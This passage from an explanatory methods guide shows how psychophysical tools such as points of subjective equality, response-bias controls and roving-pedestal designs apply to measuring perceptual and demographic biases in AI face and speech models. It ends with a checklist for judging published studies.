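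The illusion changed c but not d′. When the researchers simulated a change in the decision rule instead, both measures had values similar to those for the illusion. This is because c measures the position of the cut-off relative to the internal responses, so it changes when either moves. Witt and colleagues describe one exception, in which some trials contain no stimulus. A perceptual effect can then change the responses to the stimulus but not the responses to its absence, which changes d′. This exception does not apply to a male–female continuum, where every trial shows a face.

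García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana trace many such shifts to indecision. In their model, an observer can reach three judgments, such as "left", "right" and "centre", even if the experimenter accepts only two answers. Suppose someone cannot decide about any face that looks as if it lies between α = 0.45 and α = 0.55. Their PSE is 0.45 if they answer "female" whenever undecided, and 0.55 if they answer "male". If they guess evenly, their PSE is 0.50 but their curve is shallower, so they seem less precise than they are. If the range they cannot decide about is not centred on 0.50, the PSE shifts even when they guess evenly.

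In a reply to Morgan and colleagues, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2013) argued that showing one stimulus at a time makes it impossible to separate response bias from perceptual effects. Allowing a third answer does not remove the problem, because the point where "centre" answers are most common depends on both the observer's perception and the position of the zone of indecision. Letting a model answer "can't tell" therefore does not show why the unclear region lies where it does.

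### Designs that separate the causes

One remedy is to reverse which answer goes with each perception on some trials. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, asked people whether a nearly horizontal grating pointed up or down relative to an imaginary mark on its right. On other trials, the imaginary mark was on the left, so the same tilt required the opposite key. A preference for the "up" key would shift the curve in opposite directions for the two marks, whereas a perceptual bias would shift it the same way for both. Of 32 participants, 30 had a detectable perceptual bias and 15 a detectable response bias.

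Reviewers of the paper by Linares and colleagues pointed out that each curve was based on only a few trials, so the study may have missed some small biases. One reviewer also asked why anyone concerned about response bias would show single stimuli when a strict 2AFC task can control it.

A researcher can easily reverse the answers with a language model by asking for "X" if the face is female and "Y" if it is male, then swapping the letters. Averaging the two PSEs removes the preference for a letter, just as swapping the order of the options and averaging removes position bias. But the averaged PSE still combines any tendency to call faces female, whichever letter that requires, with the model's internal midpoint.

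Linares and colleagues faced the same objection, because their participants might have favoured "clockwise" regardless of the key. They therefore added a task that asked whether the grating was aligned with the mark, so that neither answer meant "clockwise". The perceptual biases from the two tasks correlated at 0.81, which makes a preference for "clockwise" an unlikely explanation.

When the task shows two stimuli, the researcher can reverse the question instead. *Shape perception enhances perceived contrast* reports that people judged a disk containing a recognisable shape to be brighter than one containing random lines. They might have picked the shape whenever they saw no difference, so the researchers asked seven of them which disk was darker. That habit would have reversed the effect, but the shift was 8.1%, compared with 8.6% before. *The length of a piece of string* uses the same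 check by asking which line is larger and then which is smaller. Similarly, a researcher who asks a model which of two people earns more can also ask who earns less. If the model picks the same person both times, it tends to pick that person for reasons unrelated to income.

Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, recommend a strict 2AFC task with a "roving pedestal", an offset that changes unpredictably between trials. In one experiment, observers saw two tilts in succession and chose the one closer to vertical. Because of the offset, they could not know which was physically closer, so a simple rule for answering when unsure could not produce results that looked like a perceptual bias.

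A vision-language model could do a similar task with faces. Suppose it sees faces at α = 0.40 and α = 0.50 and must choose the one closer to the boundary between male and female. It should choose the second face if its boundary is at 0.50, but the first if its boundary is at 0.44, which is only 0.04 away. A preference for the word "female" would not produce this pattern. But the model has to understand the question, and the result still depends on how the researcher made the faces.

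Response habits can also hide a perceptual bias. When Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon tested themselves on an illusion of misaligned lines, they found biases of 3.4, 4.2 and 3.9 degrees with the roving pedestal, but only 0.7, 2.9 and 1.8 degrees with single stimuli. One explanation they offer is that experienced observers tend to use both answers equally often.

Another option is to show the model no face. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (Sridharan, Steinmetz and colleagues, 2013) uses trials without a stimulus to estimate how readily an observer gives each answer. A researcher could show a model an empty oval and ask whether the face is male or female. With b = 0.9 and no evidence either way, the model would answer "female" 71% of the time. But it may lean differently when there is a face to judge, so this is at best a rough estimate of b.

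The formula for the PSE suggests a further test of models using blurred faces, which should make the curve shallower. If k falls from 15 to 7.5 while m and b stay the same, the PSE of a model with m = 0.50 and b = 0.9 will fall from 0.44 to 0.38, while the PSE of a model with m = 0.44 and b = 0 will stay at 0.44. Raising the temperature would not distinguish these models, because it reduces b and k in the same proportion. The weak point of the test is its assumption that blurring does not change m, which a researcher would have to check with several kinds of degradation.

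Comparing contexts also works with observers who can't follow verbal instructions. In *How to reward animals based on their subjective percepts*, Dong, Lengyel and colleagues (2025) had a monkey judge the direction of moving dots against three interleaved backgrounds, two of which biased its judgments in opposite directions. They attributed the shift with the neutral background to response bias and subtracted it from the shifts with the other two. The subtraction is valid only if the response bias is the same in every context. Dong and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable when the animal has nothing to gain by changing its rule between contexts.

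They also simulated a learner rewarded for physically correct answers. Over about 20 sessions, it adjusted its decision rule in each context until the measured bias disappeared, even though its simulated perception had not changed. Similarly, if a company fine-tunes an AI model by rewarding even-handed answers, the model's PSE may move to 0.5 while its underlying representation stays the same.

*Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* notes that researchers cannot tell a changed criterion from a changed representation without directly measuring the observer's internal state. This is difficult in people, but anyone with a model's weights can record its internal values at every layer.

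### A stronger design with a speech model

English words can begin with "tr" or "sl" but hardly ever with "tl" or "sr". When people hear a sound between "l" and "r", they tend to report "r" after a "t" and "l" after an "s". In *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models*, de Heer Kloots and Zuidema (2024) looked for this effect in Wav2Vec2, a widely used speech model. They made the syllables "lih" and "rih" with two synthetic voices, put different consonants in front, and morphed each "l" version into the matching "r" version in 11 steps, numbered 0 to 10.

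They first tested a version of the model trained to transcribe speech, comparing the probabilities it gave to the letters "L" and "R". With no consonant in front, the model began to favour "R" at step 5. It switched at step 4 after "t" and at step 6 after "s". Since they tested only whole steps, the true gap between the "t" and "s" switching points could be anything from just over one step to just under three.

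The conclusion holds even if step 5 isn't neutral. If all the sounds were too much like "l", or if the model generally preferred to write "R", both switching points would move together and the gap between them would remain. The gap measures only the effect of the context, just as the difference between faces with and without a uniform does.

The context could still have changed the model's preference for a letter without changing how it represented the sound. de Heer Kloots and Zuidema therefore looked inside the model. At each layer, they measured whether the representation of the ambiguous sound was closer to that of a clear "l" or a clear "r". Let D_L and D_R be the distances to these two endpoints, based on the angles between vectors. The similarity to "r" was then

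1 − D_R/(D_R + D_L).

The model's 12 Transformer layers relate each moment of sound to the rest of the recording. The effect was absent in the first of these layers, emerged around the fourth, and was strongest for the most ambiguous sounds. It also appeared, more weakly, in a version trained only to predict hidden stretches of speech. That version had never produced letters, so a preference for writing "R" cannot explain the result.

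Two control models had the same architecture but no training on speech. One had random weights, and the other was trained on 600 hours of non-speech sounds. Neither showed a clear effect, which suggests that the shift came from exposure to English speech and not from the architecture or the sound files alone. The controls' measurements were noisy, though, and sometimes had high peaks, so the pattern across layers is better evidence than the single largest difference.

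The researchers started with the same syllables for every context but morphed each series separately and aligned parts of it by hand, so step 5 after "t" may differ slightly from step 5 after "s". Attaching one finished series of sounds to both consonants would rule this out. The researchers also played the sounds only to models, so "human-like" refers to the direction of the effect, not its size.

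For one voice, the model's most probable character at steps 4 to 6 of the plain series was neither "L" nor "R". De Heer Kloots and Zuidema considered only those two letters, to copy the human forced choice. This is a reasonable way to compare the evidence for the two sounds, but around the switching point it does not show what the model would write.

### Choosing a reference point

A shift is always relative to something, and the choice of reference point determines which conclusions are justified.

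| Reference point | What a difference supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the scale | The model switches off-centre on this scale | The middle may not be neutral |
| Human observers | The model and these people switch at different blends | People have biases of their own |
| Same continuum in another context | Changing the context changes the model's answers | The context may affect only the answer preference |

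The middle of the scale is a good reference point when something outside the experiment makes it neutral. Morgan and colleagues call this a natural criterion, meaning one that people can adopt from a verbal instruction without seeing an example. A vertical line and a stationary pattern both qualify, but a face made from equal parts of two photographs does not, because mixing the photographs equally doesn't guarantee that the result looks equally like both.

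Researchers in other fields also assume that the midpoint of the scale is neutral. *Context Memory Discrimination and Recognition in Humans* describes a test in which scenes change from a living room to an office. Each participant's bias is the distance between their switching point and 0.5, regardless of direction. Suppose the scenes are really balanced at 0.45. Two people who switch at 0.40 and 0.50 are equally far from that point, but the test gives them biases of 0.10 and zero. A badly centred scale normally shifts everyone's score equally, so the error cancels out when researchers compare people. It doesn't cancel out here because the scores ignore direction.

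Human observers are a useful reference point for testing whether a model agrees with people. If the blended faces look too female to both, that error cancels out in the comparison. Errors from blurred skin or ghostly outlines don't cancel out if the model reacts to them and people ignore them. A model that agrees with people can still be unfair. In the morphing experiments by Ho and colleagues, people switched between "Black" and "White" when a face was about 40% Black. A model that matched them exactly would also tend to assign mixed faces to the minority group.

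Comparing contexts gives the best evidence about what causes a shift, because the researcher changes the context and observes the result. But the comparison measures only the difference between contexts, so an error shared by both cancels out, even though it would still affect users.

It can help to combine reference points by having people and a model judge the same faces in both contexts, then comparing the sizes of their shifts. Their curves may have different slopes, so it is best to compare the changes in log-odds as well as in α.

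### Whether a model has perception and noise

Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon distinguish between measuring which stimuli an observer can tell apart and measuring how things appear. If an observer can reliably tell two stimuli apart, something inside it must respond to them differently. This is true of people, animals and machines, and requires no assumptions about experience. A shifted PSE is not as clearly linked to what happens inside the observer. With people, a convincing demonstration can help, because anyone can look at the Müller-Lyer figure and see that one line seems longer, but nobody can check a model's "illusion" this way.

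"Perceptual bias" can still be a precise term for a model if it means a shift in how the model represents the stimulus before it selects an answer. The speech study provides evidence of such a shift. When a PSE is calculated from answers alone, a neutral term such as "shifted switching point" would be better, because the answers alone aren't evidence that the representation shifted.

"Noise" is a looser analogy, because a model with fixed weights, unlike a person, responds to the same stimulus in essentially the same way every time. With k = 15, its log-odds for faces differ by 0.15 between α = 0.50 and α = 0.51, and a researcher who can read the scores will see that difference on every run. The model's JND therefore describes how quickly its answers change along the scale, not the smallest difference it can detect.

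Even if the analogy fails, the curve summarises the model's choices, and researchers can use it to compare those choices across contexts without assuming that the model perceives anything.

### From a shifted switching point to harm

Whether a shifted PSE causes errors depends on where real cases lie on the scale. For example, a face classifier with k = 15 and a PSE of 0.56 would lean towards "male". The table gives its error rates in two invented populations. For simplicity, all the women in a population share one position on the scale and all the men share another.

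| Position of women and men on the scale | Women labelled male | Men labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 2.7% | 0.4% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 35% | 8% |

The same PSE produces a gap of about two percentage points in one population and 27 in the other. A researcher cannot tell from the blended faces which gap applies, so they have to measure each group's error rates on photographs of the people who will use the system.

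CLIP often failed to choose "White" for people whom raters had labelled White. This fits its early switch to minority labels for women's faces and the finding that all the faces were almost equally similar to "White". But these results came from different tasks, so the error rates don't confirm any particular switching point. A better check would be to measure the PSEs of many classifiers and see whether those with larger shifts also have larger gaps in their error rates.

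The most direct way to test a system that makes or advises on decisions is to take real cases and change only the detail that signals group membership. In the invented hiring experiment, the name "Laura" was worth about four months of experience. That difference would change the preferred candidate only when two applicants were within about four months of a tie. Such close cases might be rare for one job and common for another, so an employer would need to swap the names on actual applications and count how many decisions changed.

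A shift can also be useful in general but harmful to some people. Expecting "r" after "t" probably helps a speech model transcribe English, but it might cause mistakes with names such as Tlaloc, the Aztec rain god. Researchers can check this by counting transcription errors for different names and groups of speakers. Conversely, a model with a centred PSE for faces could still treat men and women differently when it assesses loan applications.

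### Checklist for a published study

- **Reference point:** If the study uses 0.5, what evidence shows that the middle of the scale is neutral?
- **Stimuli:** Does the shift remain with other source pairs and another blending method?
- **Answers:** Did the researchers swap the order and labels of the answers or, with two stimuli, reverse the question?
- **Other responses:** How often did the model prefer an answer outside the permitted two, especially near the PSE?
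- **Uncertainty:** Does the interval reflect differences between stimuli, or only repeated answers to the same ones?
- **Cause:** If the study claims a perceptual bias, does it include measurements from inside the model or a design that separates perceptual bias from response bias?
- **Harm:** If the study claims that the bias harms people, did the researchers measure decisions or error rates for each group on real cases?
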